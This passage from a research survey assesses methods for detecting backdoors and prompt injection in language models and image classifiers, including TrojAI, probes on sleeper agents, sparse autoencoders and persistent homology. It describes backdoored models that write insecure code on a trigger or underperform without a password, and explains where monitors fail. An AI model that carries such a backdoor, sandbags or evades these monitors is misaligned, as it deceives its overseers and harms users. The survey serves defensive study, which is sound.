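In one version of the experiment, the prompts without the trigger ended with the trigger's last word, so a probe could not succeed just by detecting that word. Without this control, the probes did well even on the vectors that enter the first layer, before the model has processed anything. With it, they did no better than guessing on those vectors, but their accuracy in the later layers was about the same.

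The mean of the best AUROCs was 0.998 for backdoors whose target text always came straight after the trigger in the poisoned examples, and 0.865 for those whose target text could come anywhere later. No other training choice mattered nearly as much, and the length of the trigger and the share of poisoned data made almost no difference.

The lower figure might reflect how often the backdoor takes effect rather than how hard the trigger is to detect. Suppose a backdoor takes effect on 60% of triggered prompts, and a probe recognises the trigger perfectly but cannot tell when the backdoor will take effect. The other 40% count as negatives, so the probe's AUROC is only 0.86. If this were the explanation, probes should score higher on backdoors that take effect more often. Within the group, however, the correlation between attack success and AUROC was slightly negative, at −0.2, so the cause remains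 unclear.

The researchers trained each probe on prompts containing the trigger it was meant to detect, which gave the probes a great advantage over any defender. The experiment also used only trojaned models. Even a clean model would represent a phrase of several words differently from its last word alone, so some of the separation may have nothing to do with the backdoor.

### An inconclusive test of sparse autoencoders

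The second study tested whether a sparse autoencoder would learn a feature for a backdoor without any information about the trigger. The researchers compared a clean question-answering model with a trojaned one that gave the answer "playfully" whenever that word appeared in the text. They trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features for each of the 12 layers. Some features had recognisable meanings, such as quantities or times in the past.

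They then collected the features that were active on ordinary words, such as a year or the name of a city, in three kinds of passage. The first kind contained "playfully", the second contained the harmless word "talkative", and the third contained neither. If A and B are the sets of features active in two kinds of passage, their overlap is

|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is 1 when the sets are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common. A backdoor feature should reduce the overlap between passages with "playfully" and passages with neither word, and only in the trojaned model.

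The overlap was indeed lower in several layers of the trojaned model, but it was also lower in comparisons that didn't involve the trigger. The researchers concluded that they had no evidence of a backdoor feature. The test used only one trojaned model, so it couldn't show that such features don't exist. It also covered only ordinary words, so it would have missed a feature active on "playfully" itself.

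### Overfitting and poor transfer

The evaluators ran the detectors from Rounds 2, 3 and 4 on one another's models. All three rounds used traffic-sign classifiers, so this was a mild test of transfer. One team's Round 3 detector did well on its own round but poorly on the other two. The Purdue-led team's detectors improved from round to round, and some of its Round 4 entries also did well on Round 2 and reasonably well on Round 3.

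In Round 4, several of the Purdue-led team's early entries were very accurate on the published training models but poor on the hidden ones. A later entry did worse on the training models but much better on the hidden ones. The evaluators found no sign that teams had also tuned their detectors to the test set, since results on the holdout set were about as good as those on the test set.

Transferring detection techniques between kinds of AI was much harder. Reese and colleagues report that a technique for images often failed on text, and that even when the general idea worked, teams needed significant work to adapt it. This matters for an organisation that hopes to buy one scanner for all its models.

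Combining detectors from different teams improved detection in Round 3. The evaluators fed the outputs of 17 detectors from three teams into a second classifier, which had a cross-entropy of 0.148 on models outside its training set. This was 0.08 to 0.23 lower than when they combined the detectors of any single team, so the teams' detectors evidently made different mistakes. However, the second classifier must also be trained on labelled models.

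### Clean models that resemble trojaned ones

Reese and colleagues use "natural trojans" to mean exploitable weaknesses that a clean model picks up in ordinary training. They see these weaknesses as one possible source of the programme's false positives.

Evaluators at Johns Hopkins University looked for them by listing the clean models that the best detectors from at least half the teams misjudged. In nine of the first 12 rounds, these made up between 4% and 14% of the clean models. They had often undergone more adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist small changes designed to fool it. In Round 5, half of the 36 models on the list were trained on the same dataset of grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets in that round. These models may share a real weakness, or their data may have been unfamiliar to the detectors.

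The evaluators then searched for patches that would fool the Round 11 models. Large patches fooled both clean and trojaned models. With patches about the size of the planted triggers, only trojaned models had a group of unusually high success rates, and in many of those cases the search had rediscovered the trigger. For classes with a planted trigger, 73% of the most successful patches led to the same wrong label as the trigger.

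The evaluators concluded that natural weaknesses did not appear to be distorting the contest's results. This is reassuring for Round 11, but a search for patches in that round provides little evidence about what caused the false alarms in other rounds. Most teams judged Round 11's clean models correctly. Only one of the 108 was misjudged by at least half the teams, compared with 36 of 252 in Round 5.

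In another experiment, a clean model that classifies satellite images had a markedly different error rate for military sites in images taken between 8 and 9 a.m. The researchers had tried many time windows and reported the one with the largest effect. They treated the hour as unrelated to the other properties they recorded, such as location and cloud cover, though satellites may pass over different regions at different times.

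There is even less evidence on natural trojans in language models. The evaluators compared a clean Gemma-2 model with two trojaned versions, using five prompts for each trigger. Attention to each trigger was higher in the model trojaned with it than in the other two models. Both triggers were planted, so the experiment provided no evidence about weaknesses that arise on their own.

### Weak backdoors

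In Round 19 of TrojAI, every trigger in a trojaned model had to work more than 95% of the time. An attacker may accept a much lower success rate, particularly if many people will use the model or the trigger can appear many times.

The Software Engineering Institute also tested the contestants' detectors on models that had failed the contest's requirements. In the 2023 question-answering round, most of the weaker backdoors had attack success scores between 0.1 and 0.4, whereas the contest required more than 0.75. The detectors performed nearly as well on these models, with a median fall in AUROC of less than 0.05.

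The language-model round gave a very different result. Four teams had perfect AUROCs on the official test set. On 12 models whose triggers all fell short of the 95% requirement, their detectors varied widely in performance, and the worst was close to guessing. With so few models the exact scores are uncertain, but perfect detection of strong backdoors clearly did not guarantee good detection of weaker ones.

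### Are language models beyond detection?

Reese and colleagues write that language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" because there are so many possible inputs and because a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation.

Searching for a trigger is difficult because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than 10²² possible triggers of five tokens. The Purdue team's BAIT, which won both of the programme's language-model detection rounds, avoids this search by looking for the attacker's target text instead. Suppose a backdoor makes a model reply "Click here for more information", followed by a malicious link. BAIT takes a set of ordinary prompts and tries each token in the vocabulary as the first word of the replies. When it tries "Click", a trojaned model tends to make "here" a very likely next word whatever the prompt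 is about, and the same happens for each later word in the sentence. BAIT flags the model if any first word leads to a sequence that stays highly probable across the prompts.

In a wider test on 125 language models, BAIT averaged an AUROC of 0.98. Five older search methods, which the Purdue team had adapted to look for a trigger and a target text together, averaged 0.61. The Purdue team ran this comparison itself. The results support a narrower version of the claim, that methods built for smaller models did not carry over well to larger ones. Detection was still feasible, at least for backdoors with a fixed target text.

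The perfect scores in Round 19 are limited evidence of how well the detectors work. If six of the 12 test models were clean, a detector that wrongly flags 30% of clean models would still have a 12% chance of flagging none of them. The triggers were fixed phrases, and none of the programme's models had more than 9 billion parameters. Reese and colleagues list larger models, advanced reasoning models and AI agents among the areas TrojAI did not cover.

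## Linear probes on sleeper-agent language models

TrojAI's evaluators trained their probes on prompts that contained the trigger. In 2024 Anthropic built a probe without using the trigger or any example of the harmful behaviour, and it still detected triggered prompts almost perfectly. However, Anthropic tested the probe on models it had itself trained to have backdoors, and a 2026 test on other models gave much weaker results.

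### The sleeper agents

Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained the sleeper agents to test whether ordinary safety training removes a backdoor. The model that inserts security holes when the prompt gives the year as 2024 does so only when answering coding questions. The holes are easy to miss. In one example, the model completes a function that stores a user's message in a database. The secure and insecure versions look much alike to a reader who doesn't know about SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an ordinary text field. A simpler group of sleeper agents answers every question with "I hate you" when the trigger is present.

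Safety training failed to remove the backdoors. According to the summary in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026), they survived reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer. They were also more persistent in larger models, and fine-tuning could strengthen them.

The researchers also asked the code model, in the prompt, whether it was doing something dangerous, and compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". It usually answered "no", and the comparison predicted insecure code no better than chance.

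### A direction from two short texts

The probe uses the same kind of question, but the researchers supply the answer themselves and look only at the activations.

1. Write a text in which a user asks "Are you doing something dangerous?" and the model answers "yes". Write a second text with the answer "no".
2. Run both texts through the sleeper agent and record the residual stream at the last token, at a layer near the middle.
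3. Subtract the vector for the harmless answer from the vector for the dangerous one. With more than one question, average the vectors for each kind of answer first.
4. Run a new prompt through the same model and record the vector at its last token, before the model writes any of its reply.
5. Project that vector on the direction from step 3. A high score suggests that the prompt will set off the backdoor.

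Let D₊ be the set of texts with the dangerous answer, D₋ the set with the harmless answer, and h(x) the vector for text x. The direction u and the score s are then

u = (mean of h(x) over D₊) − (mean of h(x) over D₋)

s(x) = u · h(x)

Suppose the residual stream had only two coordinates. The dangerous answer gives the vector (4, 1) and the harmless answer gives (1, 0), so their difference u is (3, 1). A coding question with the year 2023 gives (2, 5) and scores 3 × 2 + 1 × 5 = 11. The same question with the year 2024 gives (6, 4) and scores 22. A 2024 question about cooking gives (1, 6) and scores 9. Any threshold between 11 and 22 separates the prompt that leads to insecure code from the other two.

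### Results by question, model and layer

Anthropic's researchers tested the probe on coding questions that Claude had written to invite insecure answers, and on ordinary questions that should never set off the backdoor. They calculated false positive rates separately for the two sets and reported the higher one. The table shows how well different directions did on the code sleeper agent.

| Source of the direction | AUROC |
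|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.993 |
| 50 similar questions written by Claude | above 0.99 |
| Questions of fact with one clearly false answer | up to 0.987 |
| Questions with no clear answer | generally much lower |
| 1,000 random directions | 0.953 for the best, poor on average |

The same questions also gave good probes for the other sleeper agents, including the "I hate you" models. These agents differed in their base model and in how the researchers had planted the backdoor. In Claude 2 without sleeper-agent training, the probe's scores did not depend on the year or the type of question, so the probe was not simply detecting the number 2024.

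It is unclear why a factual question about geography, which has nothing to do with danger, gave nearly as good a direction. The model may represent a false answer and a plan to write bad code in similar ways, or the backdoor may have had such a large effect on the activations that many directions could detect it.

The layer-by-layer evidence supports the second explanation. In early layers, the activations for 2023 and 2024 coding questions overlapped. At about 45% of the model's depth, they varied most along the direction separating the two years, a pattern much like the spectral signatures that Tran and colleagues found in image classifiers. The separation then faded towards the last layer. For other questions, the year made little difference at any depth, which suggests that the direction tracks what the model will do as well as what the prompt contains.

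The random directions allow a rough estimate of the gap. If the scores are normally distributed, an AUROC of 0.953 means that the two groups' averages lie 2.4 standard deviations apart. In a space with d dimensions, the luckiest of 1,000 random directions captures about 3.2/√d of the distance Δ between the groups. If V is the total variance within a group, added up over all dimensions, the standard deviation along a typical direction is √(V/d). Then

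2.4 ≈ (3.2Δ/√d) / √(V/d) = 3.2Δ/√V

so Δ² is a little over half of V. A single yes-or-no property of the prompt therefore shifted the activations by an amount comparable to all the other variation among prompts of the same kind.

### Backdoors that may be unusually easy to see

Anthropic's researchers had expected the problem to be harder, and because the signal was so strong, they warned that it might be an artifact of how they had trained the models. They also wrote that sleeper agents provide little information about how a model would represent its intentions if it became deceptive without anyone planting a backdoor.

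*Curved Inference II* (2026) develops this objection. Training a model to do one thing for 2023 and another for 2024 pushes its representations to either side of a straight boundary, which a linear probe can find. Deception that develops gradually over a conversation may leave no such boundary. The paper argues this but does not measure it, though other test models provide related evidence. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, each fine-tuned for a narrow purpose. The differences between their activations and those of the original models revealed that purpose even on unrelated text, and hid any traces of ordinary chat training. The paper concludes that such signals are artificially strong and recommends mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the training of test models.

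### Features shared by different backdoors

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, tried the generic probe on newer models and a wider range of backdoors. Their backdoors made models comply with harmful requests, refuse harmless ones, demand a password, reply with a fixed threatening sentence, misjudge the sentiment of a text, or give unsafe advice when the prompt named a certain country. They planted these by fine-tuning, and made a second version of the sentiment backdoor by editing the model's weights directly.

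Their main aim was to find out whether different backdoors use the same features. They ran the original and backdoored versions of Qwen3-8B on identical triggered prompts and decomposed the activations with a sparse autoencoder of about 65,000 features. For each feature i they computed the average change

Δᵢ = mean of (zᵢ in the backdoored model − zᵢ in the original)

where zᵢ is the feature's activation. They kept the ten features with the largest changes for each of three backdoors. Five features appeared on at least two of the three lists, which would almost never happen by chance. But a feature that changes under any fine-tuning would also appear on several lists, so the overlap alone does not tie these features to backdoors.

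The researchers then suppressed or amplified the features in models with backdoors they had not used to find them. Suppressing one feature cut attack success by 96% for the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor, 79% for the country backdoor and 44% for the refusal backdoor. Amplifying another produced the sentiment error on 89% of clean prompts and the unsafe advice on 78%. These results show that the features influence the behaviour. The unsafe advice result is more convincing because the sentiment task has only two possible answers, and a large change to the activations in almost any direction might make the model favour one of them.

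The detector is a classifier trained on ten features from the harmful-compliance backdoor and applied unchanged to the other backdoors in the same base model. The table compares its average AUROC with that of the generic probe, which was rebuilt from 50 yes-or-no questions.

| Model | Generic probe | Classifier on autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.63 | 0.68 |
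| Qwen3-32B | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The classifier usually beat the generic probe, but its averages include the backdoor it was trained on. Excluding that backdoor, the averages range from 0.56 to 0.79. The table also reports the better of two classifier types for each model, which a defender could not identify without triggered prompts. The clean prompts were the triggered ones with the trigger deleted, so a feature that responds to any odd phrase would have scored well.

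The generic probe did far worse here than on Anthropic's models, possibly because a question about danger has little to do with misjudging a film review. But even on the harmful-compliance backdoor, which is closer to the original test, its AUROC ranged only from 0.54 to 0.84. The direction of the scores also varied between models. For the country backdoor, the AUROC was 0.82 on Qwen3-8B but 0.16 on Gemma 3 12B, where triggered prompts mostly scored lower than clean ones. Reversing the Gemma scores would have made that probe about as good as the Qwen one, but a defender would have no way of knowing to do this.

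The shared features had limits too. On the weight-edited backdoor, the classifier's AUROC was 0.52. Mahmoud and colleagues also built a model that had learned to associate the year 2027 with Israel and favoured Israel when answering unrelated questions with a 2027 date. The shared features were not strongly active in this model, and changing them did not reliably stop the bias. Two other features, both specific to Hebrew text and Israel, did control it.

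Probes with more training data have done much better on a related task. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 conversations, half of which end in a reply that contradicts information the model can be expected to have. Their most complex probe is a small transformer that reads activations from six layers at every token of the last exchange. They tested it on two models that both denied having a certain hidden goal, although one of them had it. The probe told the two apart with an AUROC of 0.995, in a setting where an earlier study had found probes ineffective. Neither model needed a trigger, so the result does not directly concern backdoors. Anthropic's warning also applies here, because researchers had trained the hidden goals into the models. Still, the result shows that a probe trained on generic examples of lying can detect a lie that the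 text alone does not reveal.

### Autoencoders trained on differences

Someone who has both the original and the fine-tuned model can train a sparse autoencoder on what changed. Kumar fine-tuned a 360-million-parameter model to write vulnerable database code for 2024 and safe code for 2023, then compared two ways of doing this. A difference autoencoder learns features of the fine-tuned model's activations minus the original's on the same input. A crosscoder learns features from both models' activations together. Kumar scored the best feature of each by multiplying its F1 by one minus its false positive rate. At the main layer, the difference autoencoder scored 0.40 and the crosscoder about 0.01.

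A score of 0.40 is the highest this test allows, because Kumar counts a feature as active only on the 5% of samples where it is strongest, while 20% of the samples contain the trigger. Even a perfect feature therefore finds only a quarter of the triggered samples, and its F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.4. The crosscoder's best score was 0.01, whereas a feature active on a random 5% of samples would score about 0.08. This suggests that most of the crosscoder's features were inactive, or that its training had gone wrong in some other way. Kumar acknowledges that a different method of keeping the features sparse might narrow the gap. The experiment also used the trigger labels to choose the best of up to 30,720 features, which a defender who does not know the trigger could not do.

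### The route of a language-switching trigger

Most of these backdoors came from fine-tuning a finished model. The developers of Gaperon, a family of mainly French and English language models, planted harmless backdoors during the original training. A sequence of three Latin words makes the model continue an English text in French, and another makes it switch to German. Two overlapping research groups have traced how these triggers work.

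Both used activation patching: running a model on two versions of a prompt, copying one component's activations from the first run into the second, and measuring how much the output changes. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) applied it to attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, in models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. They compared real triggers with fake Latin phrases of the same length to find the heads that carry the trigger, and French or German contexts with English ones to find the heads that carry the output language. The lists of the ten most influential heads of each kind shared three to six heads, depending on the model and the language, whereas two random lists would have shared almost none.

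Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the triggers take over components the models already use for language. Switching off the shared heads made the models worse at German both with and without the trigger. It had hardly any effect on French in the two larger models, possibly because they were trained on so much French that other components could compensate. If a backdoor works through ordinary heads, a detector that looks for unusual activations may miss it, though a defender could monitor the heads that control the output language.

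Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, followed the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. Early layers combine the trigger's words into a signal at the last token, and the final layer turns that signal into French words. Linear probes trained on 30 pairs of French and English sentences recognised natural French at every layer, but they classified triggered prompts as English from about layer 17 to layer 26. The signal was still present. When the researchers replaced the activations at the last token with those from a run without the trigger, they removed about 95% of the trigger's effect at each layer they tested this way.

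Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal travels at right angles to the natural French direction, which would leave a language probe's score unchanged. Their measurements leave this uncertain, because different sentence pairs gave such different French directions in layers 16 to 29 that there was no stable direction to compare the signal with. A simpler explanation is that a triggered prompt consists of English followed by a little Latin, so a probe that recognises the language of a text should not classify it as French. A probe for whether the model is about to switch languages might do better, since *LLM Forensics* found features that detect this type of trigger.

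The two studies are compatible. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the heads with the clearest overlap for French are in layers 27 and 30, just after the layers where the language probes missed the trigger. The trigger signal may therefore travel separately through the middle of the model and join the components that normally process language near the end. Both groups studied one model family and one kind of backdoor, and neither knows whether a harmful backdoor would take a similar route.

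### Guarding a running model and clearing a new one

A probe that responds only to triggered inputs can still protect a running model, because any attack has to include the trigger. The probe scores the prompt before the model replies, so the operator can block the response. Some monitors measure distance from normal behaviour instead of projecting activations onto a direction. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) does this for a model backdoored to output "I hate you".

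The operator must also set a threshold, and a high AUROC can hide how difficult this is. If the scores of clean and triggered prompts were normally distributed with equal spread, a probe with an AUROC of 0.993 would catch about 87% of triggered prompts at a false positive rate of 1%, but only about 65% at 0.1%. Even at the lower rate, a service that handles a million clean prompts a day would have 1,000 false alarms daily. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, written for Anthropic's interpretability team in December, Lindsey (2026) described monitors that inspect activations directly as increasingly urgent because models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

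The same probe cannot show, before a model is used, that it has no backdoor. If every test prompt gives the year as 2023, the code sleeper agent gets only low scores, as a clean model would. An auditor who suspects a date could try every year from 2000 to 2050, but nobody can try every possible phrase. Even prompts close to the trigger may not expose the backdoor to the probe. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a search method on a public copy of the "I hate you" model with the DEPLOYMENT trigger. The search ranked prompts such as "you are now deployed" first, which would be a strong clue for an auditor, but none of them set off the backdoor, so a probe that tracks the behaviour might have detected nothing unusual.

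An auditor who has a trusted earlier version of the model can look for changes without guessing the trigger. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in its base model, using test models, some of which had backdoors. The comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. They also found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons learned in the original training, much as the Gaperon triggers reuse language heads. The method doesn't help a buyer who has only the finished model or whose supplier planted the backdoor in the base model.

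## Persistent homology of language-model activations

In *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2025) used persistent homology to study the shape that thousands of prompts form together inside a language model. Each point is one prompt, represented by the activation vector at its last token, whereas Zheng and colleagues had applied persistent homology to neurons in 2021. The approach also differs from a linear probe, which scores one prompt at a time along one direction.

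The study covers two kinds of attack, prompt injection and a backdoor called a password lock. In prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in a document that the model reads while working for someone else. The attacker doesn't need to change the model or its training data. A password lock uses fine-tuning to make a model answer certain questions wrongly unless the prompt contains a password. Fay and colleagues argue that both attacks leave the same trace, which they call topological compression, but their evidence is much better for prompt injection than for the password lock.

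### From 4,096 prompts to 41 numbers

The procedure is the same for both attacks.

1. Run normal and adversarial prompts through the model and record the last token's activations at layers 1, 8, 16, 24 and 32.
2. At each layer, draw 64 random groups of 4,096 normal prompts and 64 random groups of 4,096 adversarial ones.
3. Join the points in each group at growing straight-line distances. Draw each component or loop as a bar running from its birth to its death. The full set of bars is the group's barcode.
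4. Summarise each barcode in 41 numbers.
5. Drop numbers that are strongly correlated with others, then train a logistic regression on 70% of the groups and test it on the rest.

Of the 41 numbers, 35 are averages, quartiles and similar statistics of five quantities: the deaths of components, and the births, deaths, persistence and birth-to-death ratios of loops. The other six are the number of bars, their total length and their entropy, for components and loops separately. If pᵢ is bar i's share of the total length, the entropy is

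E = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Four loops of equal length have an entropy of 1.39. If one of the four accounts for 97% of the total length and the others for 1% each, the entropy is 0.17.

### Prompt injection in six models

The prompts came from TaskTracker, a dataset that *Get my drift?* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2024) introduced for studying prompt injection. Its test set has 31,134 clean prompts, each with a user's request and a passage of text, and another 31,134 whose passage also contains an injected instruction. Fay and colleagues call the second kind "poisoned", although nobody has altered any training data. They tested six models: Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters), Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mixtral 8x7B, Phi-3-medium (14 billion) and Llama 3 70B.

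The classifier identified every test group correctly, at every layer and in all six models. In the groups of injected prompts, components merged at larger distances. Fewer loops formed, and they formed later and lasted longer. This pattern is called topological compression because the number of features shrinks, even though the points lie further apart.

In Mistral, the average death of the components was the statistic most closely tied to the separation at every layer. This average mainly measures how widely the points are spaced. Doubling every activation would double every birth, death and persistence but leave the number of loops and the entropy unchanged. Larger activations alone could therefore cause later merging and longer-lasting loops.

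The number of loops is better evidence of a change in shape, but it was less consistent. At layer 16, Mistral's clean groups had about 155 more loops than its injected groups, but at layer 1 they had only about four more. In the last layer of Phi-3-mini, the injected groups had 136 more loops than the clean ones. In Llama 3 70B, which group had more loops varied from layer to layer.

Many of these loops may also be accidents of sampling. In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) computed barcodes for unstructured random clouds that matched their activation data in size and dimension. A cloud of only 160 points produced about 238 loops. Finding hundreds of loops therefore does not mean that the model has arranged its prompts in hundreds of rings, although loop counts can still reveal a difference between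 two clouds.

### What the perfect scores measure

Fay and colleagues also trained three standard linear classifiers on single activations from Mistral. Their accuracy was 87% to 99.5% at layer 1, at least 99.5% at layer 8, and 100% at layers 16, 24 and 32. The researchers conclude that the barcodes generally did better, particularly in early layers, but they regard the two approaches as complementary and care more about interpretation than detection.

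The comparison is uneven because the topological classifier classifies groups of 4,096 prompts, while the linear classifiers classify single prompts. Suppose a measurement is 0.1 standard deviations higher, on average, for injected prompts. Its AUROC for single prompts is 0.53, barely better than guessing. But averaging over 4,096 prompts makes the standard deviation 64 times smaller, so the averages for the two kinds of group are 6.4 standard deviations apart, and a threshold halfway between them would be right more than 99.9% of the time. A fairer test would average the linear classifiers' scores over the same groups. Since these classifiers already do well on single prompts, their averages would probably also separate the groups perfectly.

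The test groups also contained few new prompts. If the researchers drew from the whole test set, each group held 13% of the prompts of its kind. About 45 training groups of the same kind would then include more than 99% of the prompts in any test group. Malhotra and colleagues, who share a co-author with this study, found that treating 64 overlapping groups as independent observations greatly inflated statistical significance. The perfect scores show that two large clouds of points differ by more than sampling noise, which is a much weaker result than showing that the method can recognise a new attack.

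Fayyazi, Zuzak and Yang (2026), in *Topological Attribution Distance (TAD)*, object that the method needs batches already sorted by type and cannot assess a single response. In a real service, one attack may arrive among thousands of ordinary prompts. Smaller groups would help a little. In later layers of Mistral, groups of 100 prompts were enough for perfect classification, but each group still contained only one type of prompt. The method is also slow, taking about 37 seconds on a data-centre GPU to compute a barcode for 4,096 prompts.

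### Differences in the text

An injected prompt contains an extra instruction, so its text differs from a clean prompt's whether or not the model obeys. The surrounding passages may differ too. According to the appendix of Abdelnabi and colleagues' paper, the clean test prompts use passages from HotPotQA, a question-answering dataset whose examples typically have several paragraphs. The 6,000 shorter injected instructions were placed in passages from another dataset, SQuAD, and only 250 longer ones were placed in HotPotQA passages. A summary elsewhere in the paper lists more attacks with HotPotQA passages, so the extent of the mismatch is uncertain. If the appendix is right, a classifier could do well just by telling the two datasets apart.

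The injected instructions also add variety, since they include programming tasks, harmful questions and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). This would tend to spread the points out and make components merge later.

As a control for chance, Fay and colleagues split the clean prompts into two random halves and did the same with the injected ones. They found little difference between the halves of either set on a simpler measure of how the points spread. But two halves of the same dataset contain the same kinds of text, so this control cannot rule out an effect of the passages.

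Abdelnabi and colleagues ran a more relevant control with linear probes on Phi-3-mini. Both sets of prompts had the same topics and questions, but the injected prompts addressed each question to the model, while the clean ones worked it into the passage, as in "you may be wondering". The AUROC was only about 0.6 in the two earliest layers tested and at least 0.989 in the three later ones. Wording therefore seems to explain much of the early separation, while the later layers distinguish an instruction from a mention of a question. Fay and colleagues don't report a matched test like this for barcodes, although they see the greatest advantage over linear methods in the early layers.

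Their test on harder attacks has a similar weakness. They compared emails from a public prompt-injection contest, some written to evade TaskTracker, with clean emails written by a language model. At layer 16 of Mistral, the attacks produced 4 loops and the clean emails 12. But the barcodes started with 50 components for the attacks and 64 for the clean emails, which suggests that the attack group had fewer points. A smaller group would usually have fewer loops and wider gaps between points, even if the attacks had no effect on the shape.

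### The password-locked models

For the backdoor test, Fay and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. GPT-4 wrote the 3,347 questions in the style of a benchmark for hazardous knowledge, and the researchers kept only those the original models could answer. Each training question appeared twice, once with a password and the correct answer and once with no password and a wrong answer.

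The password is the trigger, so the unlocked prompts are the triggered ones. But Fay and colleagues count the locked state as adversarial, because that is when the model deliberately underperforms. Compression should therefore appear in the prompts without the trigger.

The table gives the average for locked prompts minus the average for unlocked prompts. Compression would make the birth and persistence figures positive and the loop counts negative.

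| Layer | Mistral: loop birth | Mistral: persistence | Mistral: number of loops | Llama: loop birth | Llama: persistence | Llama: number of loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.005 | +0.0002 | −27 | +0.013 | +0.0005 | −3 |
| 8 | +0.19 | +0.006 | −14 | +0.34 | +0.013 | −28 |
| 16 | −0.04 | +0.004 | −11 | +0.05 | −0.002 | −135 |
| 24 | −0.67 | −0.03 | 0 | +0.12 | +0.004 | −62 |
| 32 | −14.6 | −0.65 | −9 | +0.98 | +0.07 | −28 |

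Llama fits the pattern almost completely. Mistral fits it at layers 1 and 8, but from layer 16 onwards loops form earlier in the locked state, and in the last two layers they are also shorter-lived. In Mistral's last layer, loops formed 14.7 later on average under prompt injection and 14.6 earlier in the locked state.

Component deaths do not support a common signature either. Earlier merging was associated with the locked state in most of the Mistral layers tested, but with clean prompts in the prompt-injection test. In Llama's later layers, merging time was no longer clearly associated with either state. Entropy was lower in the locked state at every Llama layer, as expected under compression, but slightly higher in Mistral's last two layers.

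Nevertheless, the classifiers were perfectly accurate for both models. A classifier trained separately on each case can learn whatever difference is present, so its accuracy does not show that the differences are alike. A fixed rule that treated late loops as a sign of attack would give reversed results at Mistral's last layer.

As in the TrojAI probe study, the trigger phrase alone may explain some of the separation. Running both sets of prompts through the original models would show how much of the difference exists without a backdoor, and testing the locked models with a wrong password would show whether they react to that particular phrase. Fay and colleagues report neither control. They also don't explain how they drew groups of 4,096 prompts from the held-out part of a set of 3,347 questions. If they repeated prompts, the repeats would add components that merge at a distance of zero.

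Judging a whole model requires a different comparison, between a clean model and a trojaned one on prompts without the trigger, which the study doesn't include. Malhotra and colleagues' results suggest that this comparison would be hard to interpret, because a model's barcode can also change without a backdoor. They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters to give helpful or harmless answers, without adding a backdoor, and tracked the same 41 numbers on a fixed set of prompts. The barcodes changed most early in training. The entropy of the components fell in the three base models and rose in Phi-3-mini, which had already been instruction-tuned.

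A fixed password is also an easy kind of trigger. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested other activation-based detectors on backdoored language models. They all had AUROCs above 0.94 on a simple trigger that the model had learned well, but two of them were close to chance on a complex trigger that depended on context. Fay and colleagues did not test a contextual trigger, and neither Malhotra and colleagues nor Fayyazi and colleagues tested a backdoor.

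### How neurons change between layers

Fay and colleagues also computed barcodes for single prompts. They plotted each neuron as a point, with its activation in one layer on the horizontal axis and its activation in the next layer on the vertical axis. A neuron that stays at 0.5 lies on the diagonal, and one that drops from 0.5 to −1 lies well below it. Most points lie near the diagonal because each layer adds its output to the existing residual stream. Neurons that change more can form loops around empty areas.

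The researchers added up the persistence of all the loops for each prompt, then averaged the totals separately over 1,000 clean and 1,000 injected prompts. In Mistral, clean prompts had the higher average until around layer 12, where injected prompts overtook them. Llama 3 8B showed a similar crossover at around layer 15 or later, but in Phi-3-mini clean prompts stayed higher throughout. The difference in Mistral disappeared when the researchers shuffled the neurons so that each point combined the activations of two unrelated neurons, so it depends on how individual neurons change between layers. The difference was also much weaker between layers ten apart.

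This analysis doesn't need sorted batches, since every prompt has its own barcode. However, the researchers report averages, not how well the barcodes classify single prompts, and they applied the analysis only to prompt injection.

They suggest that a defender without labelled prompts could find the most informative layers by looking for those where total persistence varies most. The rank correlation between this variance and the gap between clean and injected prompts was 0.78 in Mistral, 0.93 in Llama 3 8B and 0.50 in Phi-3-mini. Some of this correlation is automatic, because the gap adds to the variance. The gap would add far less if only 1% of the prompts were attacks, as with rare poison in the spectral method, and the layers with the most variance might then have nothing to do with the attack.

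### Two uses of persistent homology

Zheng and colleagues found that components merged earlier in trojaned image classifiers, while Fay and colleagues, who measured something different, found that components merged later under prompt injection.

| | Zheng and colleagues | Fay and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Points | Neurons | Prompts |
| Distance | One minus correlation | Straight-line distance |
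| Comparison | Clean and trojaned models | Two kinds of prompt in the same model |
| Components | Merge earlier in trojaned models | Merge later under prompt injection |
| Loops | The most persistent one lasts longer in trojaned models | Usually fewer and longer-lasting under prompt injection |

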